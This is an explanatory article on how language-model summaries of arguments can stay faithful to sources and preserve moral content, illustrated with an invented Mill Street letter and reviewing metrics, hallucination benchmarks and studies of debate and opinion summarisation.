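# Keeping truth and ethical content when language models summarise or combine arguments

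## What makes a summary of an argument true, and what is its ethical content?

Argument summarisation means shortening texts in which people give reasons for what they believe or want done. Large language models, programs that learn to write from very large collections of text, can produce such summaries in seconds and in any number, and people now use them to condense opinion articles, parliamentary debates and replies to public consultations. Someone who reads only the summary relies on it for the author's claim, the reasons for it, the limits the author set on it and any moral judgement that comes with it. Shortening always removes something, and whether the result is still true depends on what "true" means. It can mean that the summary matches its source, that its statements match the world, or that the argument it reports is a good one. "Ethical content" also has more than one meaning,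 and a summariser sometimes has to choose between them.

### The parts of an argument

An argument consists of a claim, or conclusion, and the reasons, or premises, that someone offers for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) distinguishes theoretical arguments, which support a statement about how things are, from practical arguments, which justify a course of action. Practical arguments make up much of politics and law, so most consultation replies and debate speeches contain them.

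In a valid deductive argument, true premises guarantee the conclusion, and no further premise can undo the guarantee. A view that has gained ground among philosophers and psychologists is that most everyday arguments only make a claim more likely or more acceptable, and that a new fact can defeat them. Qualifications matter in these arguments because they often mark how far the premises support the claim. A qualification is a word or clause that limits how surely, how widely or how long a claim holds, such as "probably", "in large cities" or "unless the price rises". If a summary omits it, the author appears to make a stronger claim on the same evidence.

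Stance is a position for or against a target, and it differs from tone. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which is negative in tone but supportive in stance. Attribution identifies who makes a claim, as in "the author argues that" or "according to the ministry". *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026) draws on 227 papers to map how researchers describe viewpoints in text. One scheme it reports splits an opinion into a topic, a holder, a claim and sometimes a sentiment. Under that scheme, a summary that omits the speaker loses part of the opinion.

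### Copying, rewriting and combining

An extractive summary copies sentences from the source, while an abstractive summary rewords the content. Copying avoids errors that rewording can introduce. *FEQA* (2020), a paper on checking summaries with questions and answers, described extractive systems as largely faithful and noted that errors grew more frequent as systems reworded more. *Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) cautioned that a system can appear to become more faithful simply by copying more. Both papers predate today's models. Even an exact copy can still mislead. If an author states an opponent's view in one sentence and rejects it in the next, a summary that copies only the first sentence reverses the author's stance.

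Aggregation combines several people's arguments or opinions into one text. In one common form, key point analysis, a system reduces a large set of arguments on one side of a question, such as arguments for keeping school uniforms, to a few short statements. It also shows how many of the original arguments match each statement. Altemeyer, Eger and colleagues (2025), in *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models*, judge the result by its coverage, the share of the main points it contains, and its redundancy, the overlap between its statements.

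Summarisation technology has changed twice. Early systems copied the passages they identified as most important, as Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025) recount in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*. Researchers then took neural networks such as BERT and BART, which had already learned from general text, and trained them further on documents paired with human-written "reference" summaries. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied a collection of BBC articles in which the references were journalists' opening sentences. These often contained true details that the rest of the article lacked, so a model trained on such pairs may learn to add details too. Large language models need no training pairs. A user asks for a summary in ordinary words, the "prompt", and in several studies people preferred the results to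 the old references. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, doubt that these preferences are conclusive. They compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. Annotators rated the human summaries higher on informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale, but found GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 more coherent. The paper dates from June 2026 and covers no later model.

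### One argument and four summaries

An invented letter to a local newspaper puts the parts together:

> The town should close Mill Street to cars during school hours, but only until the new crossing opens. Traffic there endangers children. According to the campaigner Joan Pratt, cars injured 60 pupils on the street last year. Drivers can take the ring road instead, which adds only four minutes to the journey. It is wrong to put children in danger so that adults can save time, and a council that allows this betrays the people it most owes protection.

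The claim is that the town should close the street during school hours, with the qualification that the closure ends when the crossing opens. The two factual premises are that traffic endangers children and that drivers have a short detour. The moral reason is that it is wrong to trade children's safety for adults' time, and the last sentence uses this reason to judge the council. If Pratt did give the figure of 60 but police records show six injured pupils, the figure is false but correctly attributed to Pratt.

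Each of these one-sentence summaries has a different fault:

- Qualification dropped: "The author argues that the town should close Mill Street to cars during school hours, because traffic there endangers children, drivers have another route, and it is wrong to trade children's safety for adults' time."
- Attribution dropped: "The town should close Mill Street to cars during school hours until the new crossing opens, because cars injured 60 pupils there last year, drivers have another route, and it is wrong to trade children's safety for adults' time."
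- Moral reason flattened: "The author argues that the town should close Mill Street to cars during school hours until the new crossing opens, citing danger to children, a short detour for drivers and concerns about the council's priorities."
- Judgement added: "In an overwrought appeal, the author argues that the town should close Mill Street to cars during school hours until the new crossing opens, because traffic there endangers children, drivers have another route, and it is wrong to trade children's safety for adults' time."

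Dropping the qualification turns a temporary measure into a permanent one, which a supporter of the letter might well oppose. Dropping the attribution removes both Pratt and the author, so the summariser presents a campaigner's allegation as fact. The flattened version contains nothing false, since the author does have concerns about the council's priorities, but readers cannot tell that the author calls the bargain wrong and the council's conduct a betrayal. The version with the added judgement keeps every reason, but the added adjective makes readers think less of them all.

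Three of the four also omit Pratt's figure. This makes them less complete, but a summary can leave out a detail and stay faithful if what remains keeps its meaning.

### Matching the source and matching the world

A summary is faithful if it contains only what its source states or implies. It is factually accurate if its statements are true of the world, whatever the source contains. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates unfaithfulness with an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and a summary reporting that it rejected the vaccine. Researchers call such output a "hallucination", and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still sorts hallucinations into errors of faithfulness and errors of factuality. The two properties come apart whenever the source itself is wrong, as with the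 injuries on Mill Street:

| Sentence in the summary | Faithful to the letter? | True of the world? |
|---|---|---|
| Joan Pratt puts the number of injured pupils at 60. | Yes | Yes, as a report of her claim |
| Cars injured 60 pupils. | Doubtful, because the letter credits the figure to Pratt | No |
| Cars injured six pupils. | No | Yes |
| Cars injured 600 pupils. | No | No |

If an author writes 60 where the correct figure is six, a summariser who silently corrects it makes the text more accurate but less faithful. Readers never learn that the author relied on a bad number.

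Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, give a test for whether a sentence matches its source. A sentence *s* passes for a source *P* if an ordinary reader would accept "According to *P*, *s*". The tester first fills in missing details from the context, so that "he was 25 years old" becomes a full sentence about George Harrison's age when his first solo album came out. A sentence can pass even if *P* is wrong. Rashkin and colleagues call this match with the source "attribution". The word can also mean naming the speaker, and the difference matters for Mill Street. Many readers would accept "According to the letter, cars injured 60 pupils", because its author offers the figure as evidence, so the sentence could pass even though it doesn't name Pratt.

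Researchers disagree more about additions that are true. Maynez and colleagues separated intrinsic hallucinations, which garble information from the source, from extrinsic ones, which add information the source doesn't contain. Their annotators checked one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and found one kind or the other in more than 70% of the summaries. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong, but some were right. For example, a human-written summary correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article never gave the year. Maynez and colleagues found no consensus on whether to tolerate such additions, but accepted them when they were factual and improved the summary. The systems they tested were far weaker than current models, but the dispute continues. Liu and colleagues argue that checking summaries against the source alone penalises human writers,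 who add true context on purpose more often than models do. On science news, the human summaries scored below the average of the five models when the check used only the source, and their scores recovered when it used outside knowledge.

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, give true additions a category of their own. Let *D* be the source document, *E* knowledge of the outside world and *s* a sentence of the summary, and let ⊨ mean "logically implies". Then *s* is

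- supported if *D* ⊨ *s*;
- contradicting if *D* ⊨ not-*s*;
- "Out-Dependent" if *D* alone does not imply *s*, but *D* and *E* together do;
- fabricated if *D* implies neither *s* nor not-*s*, and *D* and *E* together do not imply *s*.

One of their examples is a golf report in which a player wears a green jacket. A summary that says he won the Masters Tournament is Out-Dependent, because only readers who know golf can infer the win from the jacket. In their sample of 2,044 sentences, about 6% of those by GPT-5 were unfaithful, and on average about 9% of the models' sentences were Out-Dependent. Liu and colleagues tested newer models with other measures, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

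The scheme assumes that *D* and *E* never contradict each other, and a source with a false figure breaks that assumption. If the letter asserts 60 injuries and the police records show six, then "cars injured six pupils" is both contradicting and Out-Dependent. Worse, in classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so *D* and *E* together would support anything. For arguments with false premises, summaries have to be checked against the source and against the world separately.

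### Whether the argument is any good

Soundness is a property of the argument itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* calls a deductive argument valid if its premises could not be true while its conclusion was false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. One of its examples of a valid but unsound argument is that every toaster is golden and every golden object is a time machine, so every toaster is a time machine. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so Pratt's false figure does not show that Mill Street should stay open to cars. Six injured pupils may be reason enough to close it. When an argument is meant to support its conclusion without guaranteeing it, philosophers ask instead whether it is cogent, meaning that its premises, if true, give the conclusion real support.

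A faithful summary of a bad argument keeps its flaws. Someone who adds a missing step to make the reasoning work has improved the argument but misreported it. In practice, it is hard to tell whether a step was missing or just implied, because authors leave obvious premises unstated, and a summary that includes one may report exactly what they meant.

A reader also cannot establish that a summary is faithful to an argument by checking one sentence at a time. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, treat a debate as a network of arguments around the proposals under discussion. Each proposal starts with a strength of 0.5, which supporting arguments raise and opposing arguments lower. They then check whether each proposal ends up on the same side of 0.5 in the summary as in the debate. In their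 example, a debate on two proposals contains six arguments. One summary keeps four of them but omits both attacks on the first proposal, so it shows net support for a proposal that met net opposition. Another keeps only three and preserves the balance. Every sentence of the longer summary could match the transcript, but the summary would still mislead readers about the debate.

### Two meanings of ethical content

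Ethical content can mean the moral reasons and judgements in the source. Daffara and colleagues distinguish values, the goods or ideals that people pursue, such as freedom, from morals, which express a society's shared judgement of right and wrong. Both can serve as premises in a practical argument. The injuries and the four-minute detour support a conclusion about what the town ought to do only if the author adds the premise that it is wrong to endanger children to save adults time.

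Writers often express moral judgement through their choice of words instead of in a separate sentence. "Murdered" carries an accusation that "died" does not, and "mistakes were made" conceals who made them. Liscio and colleagues call the presentation of an act as right or wrong "moral framing". Their example is a news report that quotes campaign groups' strong condemnation of an American climate plan. "The NGOs criticized the US plan" is an accurate summary, but it leaves out the condemnation. Such wording is common. In the 400 news articles that the study used, annotators had marked 21% of some 45,000 events as morally charged.

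The other meaning concerns whether the summariser's own text insults people, demeans a group or slips in a verdict. A summary can fail here even when the source is blameless, for example by calling a civil letter an "overwrought appeal". Polite text can also demean a group. A letter might argue courteously that the new crossing should serve only children of one religion, and a filter for rude words would find nothing to remove. One response to offensive wording is neutralisation, which means rewriting a text to remove offensive, emotional or subjective language. Altemeyer and colleagues cite a 2024 system by Ziegenbein and colleagues that combines neutralisation with extracting short passages for people searching for arguments.

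The two kinds of ethical content conflict when an argument expresses its moral judgement in abusive words. Suppose the Mill Street letter ended "The council are child-killing vermin." A summary that quotes the line keeps the judgement at full strength but repeats the abuse. "The author criticises the council" is inoffensive but far too weak. "The author accuses the council, in abusive terms, of a grave wrong against children" comes closer to conveying the judgement without repeating the abuse, but it is longer, and readers have to trust the summariser's description of words they cannot see.

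That repair works because the accusation can be separated from the insult, but sometimes one phrase both accuses and insults. Daffara and colleagues list "illegal aliens" as an expression linked to conservative discourse in the United States. A summariser who writes "undocumented migrants" instead avoids a term that many readers find demeaning, and also moves the author's wording towards the other side of the debate. Quoting the phrase and naming the author would show whose it is, but would also repeat it.

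## How can one tell whether a summary is faithful?

A reader can check a one-sentence summary of the Mill Street letter by comparing it with the letter. This is impractical for thousands of summaries of long debates, so researchers score those automatically and test the scores against human ratings. They usually report the agreement as a correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

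Human ratings depend on what raters are asked to judge. Liu and colleagues had three crowd workers score each summary separately for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, because raters who give a single overall score can favour a fluent summary that leaves a lot out.

### Word overlap and similar meaning

ROUGE, introduced in 2004, counts the words or short runs of words that a summary shares with a reference text, usually a human-written summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. In its recall form, the score is the fraction of the reference's words or runs that also occur in the summary.

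ROUGE can score a summary that reverses the author's claim higher than one that reports it correctly. Suppose the reference is "The author argues the town should close Mill Street", which has nine words and eight pairs of adjacent words. A summary that inserts "not" before "close" still contains all nine words and seven of the pairs, so it scores 1 on ROUGE-1 and 0.88 on ROUGE-2. "The letter's writer wants Mill Street shut" is a fair paraphrase, but it shares only three words and one pair with the reference, so it scores 0.33 and 0.13.

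BERTScore was designed to give credit for paraphrase. A language model, BERT, turns each word or word fragment into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects how the text uses it. For each word in the reference, BERTScore finds the most similar word in the summary, then averages these similarities to get the recall. Matching from the summary to the reference gives the precision, and the F1 score combines the two. "Shut" can match "close", but the added "not" barely lowers the score because almost every other word still has a near-perfect match. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the problem grows with length, because when two long texts share a topic, their general similarity hides the places where they conflict.

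### What the source implies

An entailment check uses a model trained to decide whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. SummaC, a widely used method, applies such a model sentence by sentence. In its simplest version, let *e*(*i*, *j*) be the model's probability that source sentence *i* implies summary sentence *j*. Each summary sentence receives its highest value over all source sentences, and the score for the summary is the average of these values:

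score = (1/*m*) Σ*ⱼ* max*ᵢ* *e*(*i*, *j*), where *m* is the number of sentences in the summary.

This catches "Cars injured 600 pupils", which no sentence of the letter implies. It can wrongly reject a sentence that draws on several parts of the source, since no single source sentence supports it. It can also wrongly accept an opponent's view that the author states in one sentence and rejects in the next, because the first sentence alone implies it. With averaging, a summary with nine sound sentences and one that reverses the author's conclusion can still score about 0.9.

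The benchmark that accompanies SummaC is still in use. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of large models, tests yes-or-no judgements on two of the benchmark's collections. CoGenSumm has 400 items from CNN and the Daily Mail, and XSumFaith has 1,250 items from the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues annotated. The BBC summaries are much more abstractive, so shared words are a weaker clue to faithfulness and a checker has to rely more on meaning. Both collections consist of news, so a good result on them is little evidence of how well a checker handles premises and conclusions.

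QAFactEval picks noun phrases from the summary, and one model writes a question to which each phrase is the answer. A second model answers the question from the source, and the method compares its answer with the original phrase. For "Cars injured 600 pupils", the question might be "How many pupils did cars injure?", and the answer from the letter is 60, which doesn't match. Words such as "only", "probably" and "wrong" are not noun phrases and seldom become answers, so the method is weakest on qualifications and moral judgements. It also misses omissions, because all its questions come from the summary. For "Cars injured 60 pupils", for example, the answers agree although the summary leaves out Joan Pratt.

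Other methods split a summary into single claims and check each one. Liu and colleagues used four of them, FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore and FaStFact, to compare claims with outside knowledge, which measures factual accuracy, not faithfulness. On all four, human summaries scored higher on average than those of the five 2026 models, by 0.04 to 0.13. The models' errors were most common in claims that required reasoning or synthesis.

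The same splitting can test faithfulness if the checker looks for evidence only in the source. However, it can remove the link between a claim and the reason given for it. "The town should close Mill Street because the detour is short" becomes two claims, that the town should close the street and that the detour is short. The letter supports both, but its main reason for the closure is the danger to children, and the short detour only answers an objection. A claim-by-claim check therefore cannot detect that the summary has given the author a different reason.

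### Precision and coverage

Most of these checks start from what the summary contains, so they need a companion that starts from the source. The Mill Street letter makes eight points:

1. The town should close Mill Street to cars during school hours.
2. The closure should last only until the new crossing opens.
3. Traffic there endangers children.
4. Joan Pratt says that cars injured 60 pupils last year.
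5. Drivers can take the ring road.
6. The detour adds only four minutes.
7. It is wrong to endanger children so that adults can save time.
8. A council that allows this betrays the people it most owes protection.

Suppose a summary makes these five statements:

| Statement | Does the letter support it? | Point covered |
|---|---|---|
| The author wants Mill Street closed to cars during school hours. | Yes | 1 |
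| Traffic on the street endangers children. | Yes | 3 |
| Cars put the children there at risk. | Yes | 3 again |
| Drivers can take the ring road. | Yes | 5 |
| Most parents back the closure. | No | None |

Precision, the share of the summary's statements that the source supports, is 4/5 = 0.8, while coverage is 3/8 = 0.375. If the summary contained only its first statement, precision would rise to 1 and coverage would fall to 0.125. A system judged only on precision can therefore do well by writing very little. The F1 score, 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage), guards against this because it also depends on coverage. It is 0.51 for the longer summary and 0.22 for the single statement.

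Even together, coverage and precision depend heavily on choices made by the person who sets up the test. Someone who counts the ring road and the four-minute detour as one point gets a coverage of 3/7, or 0.43. Weighting all points equally also hides which ones are missing. The summary above omits the time limit and both moral judgements, but it has the same coverage as a summary containing points 1, 2 and 7, which would represent the letter much better. The missing time limit might affect precision too. A lenient checker accepts the first statement because the letter calls for a closure, while a strict one rejects it because the letter proposes only a temporary one, and precision drops to 0.6.

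### Hallucination benchmarks

Hallucination benchmarks give many models the same documents to summarise and report how often each model adds or distorts something. Most measure something close to precision and ignore coverage. One of the best known is the *Hallucination Leaderboard* from Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations. In August 2025, the leaderboard still ranked models on an older set of 1,000 articles. By then the best models had similar scores, and Vectara replaced the set later that year.

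The new set has more than 7,700 articles in fields such as law, medicine, finance and politics, some of them as long as 32,000 tokens (words or word fragments). Each model must summarise each article in at most a fifth of its length, without inferring anything or using outside knowledge. Vectara's detector, HHEM, then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published rate is the share of a model's summaries that count as hallucinations. Because a model could improve its rate by not summarising difficult articles, Vectara also publishes the share of articles that each model summarised.

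At the launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer and more capable model, had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%. Rates were higher for complex articles and tended to rise with length. The launch results include no models released in 2026.

These percentages depend heavily on the unit of counting. Vectara counts summaries, and one with a single wrong date can count the same as one that is mostly invented. The figure of about 6% that Ding and colleagues found for GPT-5 is a share of sentences. If errors struck sentences independently at that rate, about 46% of ten-sentence summaries would contain at least one. The rates also include the detector's own mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a paper from Vectara itself, concedes that trained detectors and model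 judges still struggle to identify hallucinations. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means having a model write from documents that a search has found.)

The paper's remedy is FaithJudge, a language model that judges new output using hallucinations that human annotators have already marked. It covers summaries, question answering and the conversion of data into text. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives hallucination rates of 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.9% for GPT-4.1, 16.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. These rates aren't comparable with those in the HHEM list because the tasks and the judge differ. Liu and colleagues tested newer models, but their four claim checkers don't produce comparable rates either.

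### Scoring sets of key points

Altemeyer and colleagues compared several systems for key point analysis on coverage and redundancy. Two older systems, BarH and SMatchToPr, choose good short arguments as candidate key points, match the remaining arguments to them and remove near-duplicates. The other two, USKPM and the researchers' own MCArgSum, sort the arguments into groups and then have a language model write a key point for each group. They also tested versions of the older systems in which GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5-72B or Qwen3-32B wrote either the candidates or the final key points.

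Every measure in the study compares a system's key points with a reference list that people prepared. Soft-Recall finds the closest generated key point for each reference and averages the similarities. The Coverage Score counts a reference as covered if at least one generated key point matches it above a threshold. For the third measure, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to count how many references the generated set covered and averaged the results of ten runs.

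Four annotators who knew the field well did the same counting by hand for 126 generated summaries. Their own scores correlated at 0.70 with one another for coverage and at 0.72 for redundancy. The automatic measures of coverage agreed with the annotators' average to very different degrees:

| Measure of coverage | Correlation over all topics | Correlation within each topic and side |
|---|---|---|
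| Soft-Recall with BERTScore | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Soft-Recall with an entailment model | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Coverage Score with BarH's matching model | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini counting references | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The last row gives the result for the best of nine settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The worst setting still reached 0.73 over all topics. For redundancy, the correlation between the model's counts and the annotators' counts was as high as 0.85.

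Altemeyer and colleagues then ranked the systems by a score that was two-thirds coverage and one-third lack of redundancy. BarH with Qwen3-32B writing the final key points came first on both test collections, scoring 0.925 and 0.900, compared with 0.848 and 0.770 for the original BarH. Llama 3.3 70B did worst, mainly because it wrote fragments such as "Offers freedom". The researchers tested no model from 2026.

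The score is a good measure of whether a system finds the expected points, but a poor test of faithfulness. Suppose a system adds an argument that nobody made. That argument matches no reference, so coverage stays the same. If it also differs from the other key points, it counts as another unique statement, so redundancy stays the same or falls. The weighted score then cannot fall and may rise. The method also needs a reference list, which a government with 10,000 new consultation replies will not have.

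### Whether a debate keeps its balance

Cunningham and colleagues compare the summary directly with the debate, without using a reference summary. In their network of arguments, each proposal starts with a strength of 0.5 and each argument from a speech starts at 0.2. Other speeches can raise or lower an argument's strength. When two arguments of strength *v* and *w* push in the same direction, their combined force is *v* + *w* − *vw*. A proposal with combined support *s* and combined attack *a* has a final strength of 0.5 + 0.5(*s* − *a*).

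Suppose a proposal has one supporter and two attackers, each with a strength of 0.2. The attackers' combined force is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.36, so the proposal's strength is 0.5 + 0.5(0.2 − 0.36) = 0.42, which means net opposition. If a summary leaves out both attackers, the proposal's strength rises to 0.60 and it appears to have net support.

The study defines five metrics on these networks:

- Argument relevance is the share of speech arguments that bear on a proposal, directly or through other arguments.
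- The pro-con ratio is the share of arguments for a proposal among all those for or against it.
- D-preferability-consistency is the share of proposals that keep their status as accepted or not. A proposal counts as accepted if it belongs to a largest possible set of arguments that do not attack one another and that answer every attack from outside.
- Balance-consistency is the share of proposals that stay on the same side of 0.5.
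- ε-accuracy is the share of proposals whose strength in the summary lies within a margin ε, here 0.1, of their strength in the debate.

The researchers had two Claude models, Sonnet and the smaller Haiku, summarise two European Parliament debates from a collection covering 2006 to 2008, and they scored the summaries with both old and new measures:

| Score | Debate 1, Sonnet | Debate 1, Haiku | Debate 2, Sonnet | Debate 2, Haiku |
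|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| BERTScore | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Entailment | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Argument relevance | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Mean pro-con ratio (0.53 and 0.50 in the debates) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| D-preferability-consistency | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Balance-consistency | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| ε-accuracy | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

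BERTScore is nearly the same for all four summaries, and Haiku's summary does better on the entailment check in the first debate. Sonnet does better on balance-consistency and ε-accuracy in both debates, but these measures show that even its summaries often changed the balance. The perfect scores for d-preferability-consistency are weak evidence of faithfulness, because no proposal counted as accepted in the first place.

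One provision in the second debate called for the EU to continue its "Better Regulation" programme. Its strength was 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's. Haiku's summary turned a contested proposal into one with near-consensus support, mostly by leaving out objections. Sonnet's result shows a weakness of balance-consistency as a test. The provision's strength moved by only 0.07, well within the margin for ε-accuracy, but it crossed 0.5, so it counts as a failure. Many provisions in the debates were close to 0.5, and some of the low balance scores may reflect such small shifts. Small shifts do not explain all of Haiku's low scores, however. In a sample of seven provisions with strengths from 0.47 to 0.60 in the debate, its summary put every one between 0.82 and 1.00.

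The networks contain errors. To build them, a model has to decide whether one statement in each pair supports the other, attacks it or does neither. On 481 pairs labelled by people, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 74% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 68%, and the researchers used Haiku because it was cheaper. Human coders with expertise in EU politics agreed on only 77% of the pairs, so the task is difficult for people too. Haiku sometimes seems to label statements as support too readily. For example, it counted a speaker's general remark that isolation was not an option for Europe as support for the regulation programme. Such labels could inflate a proposal's strength. Changing the starting strength of speech arguments to 0.15 or 0.25 did not change the main pattern. The study covers only two debates, and it does not test whether readers find the higher-scoring summaries more faithful.

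### Asking people whether a summary represents them

Members of the public can also judge summaries of public opinion. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) does this on a large scale with a collection called DeliberationBank. It contains 3,000 opinions, written by 300 people in the United States for each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Half the questions had two opposing sides and half were open-ended. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B then wrote 750 summaries of different-sized samples of these opinions.

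A separate group of 4,500 people judged the summaries, six to each. Every judge first wrote an opinion on the question, then rated one summary from 1 to 5 and compared it with another. They did so on four dimensions:

- representativeness, or how well the summary captured the judge's own opinion;
- informativeness, or how much varied and detailed content it conveyed without repetition;
- neutrality, or whether it avoided biased language and kept a balanced stance;
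- policy approval, or how suitable it seemed as a basis for decisions.

The judges had not contributed any of the opinions being summarised. If nobody in the sample shared a judge's view, a faithful summary would leave that view out and could get a low mark for representativeness. The ratings therefore measure how well a summary represents the wider public, which depends on who was in the sample as well as on how the model summarised their opinions.

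The researchers gave general language models the same questions, opinions, summaries and instructions as the human judges. No model's scores correlated with the human scores above 0.4 on any dimension. In the rating task, the highest correlations were around 0.30 to 0.35, for representativeness and policy approval. Very small models did poorly on everything.

This differs from the 0.80 that GPT-4o-mini reached in the study by Altemeyer and colleagues, but the tasks were also very different. In that study, GPT-4o-mini counted matches with a fixed list, and the researchers compared its counts with the average of four specialists, which smooths out individual quirks. In DeliberationBank, a model had to predict how one person would feel about a summary, given a short statement of that person's opinion. Because each judgement came from a single person, some of the gap may be human variation that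 no automatic judge could predict.

The researchers also trained their own judge, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of the human judgements and tested it on the other 900. It is a small language model that takes a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and gives a score between 0 and 1 on each dimension. Its scores correlated with people's at about 0.48 on average, compared with about 0.20 for the best general model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It took about 0.03 seconds per judgement, while most of the large models took more than eight. But it had an advantage over them, because its training data probably included other people's ratings of nearly every summary in the test. Six people had judged each summary, and the judgements were split at random between training and testing.

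A correlation of 0.48 is too low to tell reliably whether a given person would feel represented by a given summary. A judge that is often wrong about individuals can still rank models correctly if its errors cancel out over many judgements. The researchers checked this by ranking the five models behind the summaries by human scores and then by DeliberationJudge's scores. The rank correlation was 0.70 overall, with 1.00 for informativeness, 0.90 for both neutrality and policy approval, and 0.60 for representativeness. These figures are fragile because there were only five models. Swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation to 0.90, and a random order would reach 0.70 or more about 12% of the time.

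Liu and colleagues also compared rankings, using their five 2026 models as judges but excluding each model's verdicts on its own summaries. Depending on the dataset and the model, these judges preferred the human summary in 70 to 95% of cases, and crowd workers preferred it in 66 to 90%. The two groups agreed on the overall winner but may have disagreed about individual summaries.

DeliberationJudge later scored 18 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on the original 3,000 opinions. GPT-5 Mini scored highest, at 0.622, and Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, scored lowest, at 0.550. Most of the models represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. The published margins of error, about 0.005, reflect variation between the scores, not the chance that DeliberationJudge itself is wrong. The top four models are within 0.008 of one another, which is too close for a judge with this record to rank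 them.

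## What is lost when one argument is shortened, and how does that change what readers believe?

The Mill Street letter makes its eight points in about 80 words. A writer who has only 15 words for a summary might produce any of these:

- "The author wants Mill Street closed to cars during school hours until the crossing opens."
- "The author wants Mill Street closed to cars during school hours because traffic endangers children."
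- "The author says the council betrays children by letting adults save time at their expense."

Each summary covers about a quarter of the letter's points. The first keeps the time limit but gives no reason for it, so the claim is left without an argument. The second includes a reason but drops the limit. The third keeps the moral judgement but doesn't show what the letter proposes. A terser writer could fit in both the limit and the danger to children, but nobody could fit in all eight points, so the word limit forces the summariser to rank them. No ranking suits everyone, because a driver planning next year's commute most needs the time limit, a councillor will want to know about the accusation, and the author may care most about the danger to children.

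A language model that receives only a text and a length has to rank the text's points by importance itself. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Trienes and colleagues that found only weak agreement between what models select as important and what people select. Lee, Lee and colleagues measure how much the selection matters to someone who has to act on the summary.

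### Decisions made from short summaries

The study uses 300 management discussions from quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers give reasons to expect good or bad results and add caveats. All came from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large American firms, and covered the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. GPT-5.4-mini reduced each document to a fixed number of bullet points, about 4 to 5% of the original length.

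Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then played the investor. They read either the full document or the summary and divided their confidence among three verdicts: bearish (the outlook is poor), neutral and bullish (the outlook is good). The researchers averaged three readings of each text. If the most probable verdict after the summary differed from the one after the full document, they counted a "decision flip". They measured smaller shifts with the total variation distance,

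*d* = ½ Σ*ᵥ* |*p*(*v* after the summary) − *p*(*v* after the full document)|, where *v* runs over the three verdicts.

Suppose the full document leads to probabilities of 0.2 for bearish, 0.3 for neutral and 0.5 for bullish, and the summary leads to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The distance is ½(0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2, and the decision changes from bullish to bearish. If the summary led to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 instead, the distance would be 0.1 and the decision would remain bullish.

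Models do not always reach the same verdict twice, so the researchers also had them reread the full documents:

| Text read the second time | Filings: decisions flipped | Filings: mean distance | Calls: decisions flipped | Calls: mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full document again | 7.0% | 0.050 | 5.7% | 0.041 |
| GPT-5.4-mini's summary | 31.5% | 0.153 | 24.9% | 0.128 |

Rereading alone therefore explains less than a quarter of the flips.

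To find out what the summaries left out, the researchers split the documents into single facts and sorted them into three kinds: headline facts, which carry the main signal, such as a rise in revenue; context facts, which help the reader interpret that signal through caveats, comparisons and offsetting news; and boilerplate. In the filings, context made up 25% of the facts in the source but only 9% of those in the summaries. Random cuts would have left its share near 25%. The drop implies that a context fact was only about 30% as likely to survive as other facts, since (9/91) ÷ (25/75) ≈ 0.30. The summaries kept the claims but lost many of the qualifications and counter-reasons, much as Haiku's summary lost objections in the debate that Cunningham and colleagues studied.

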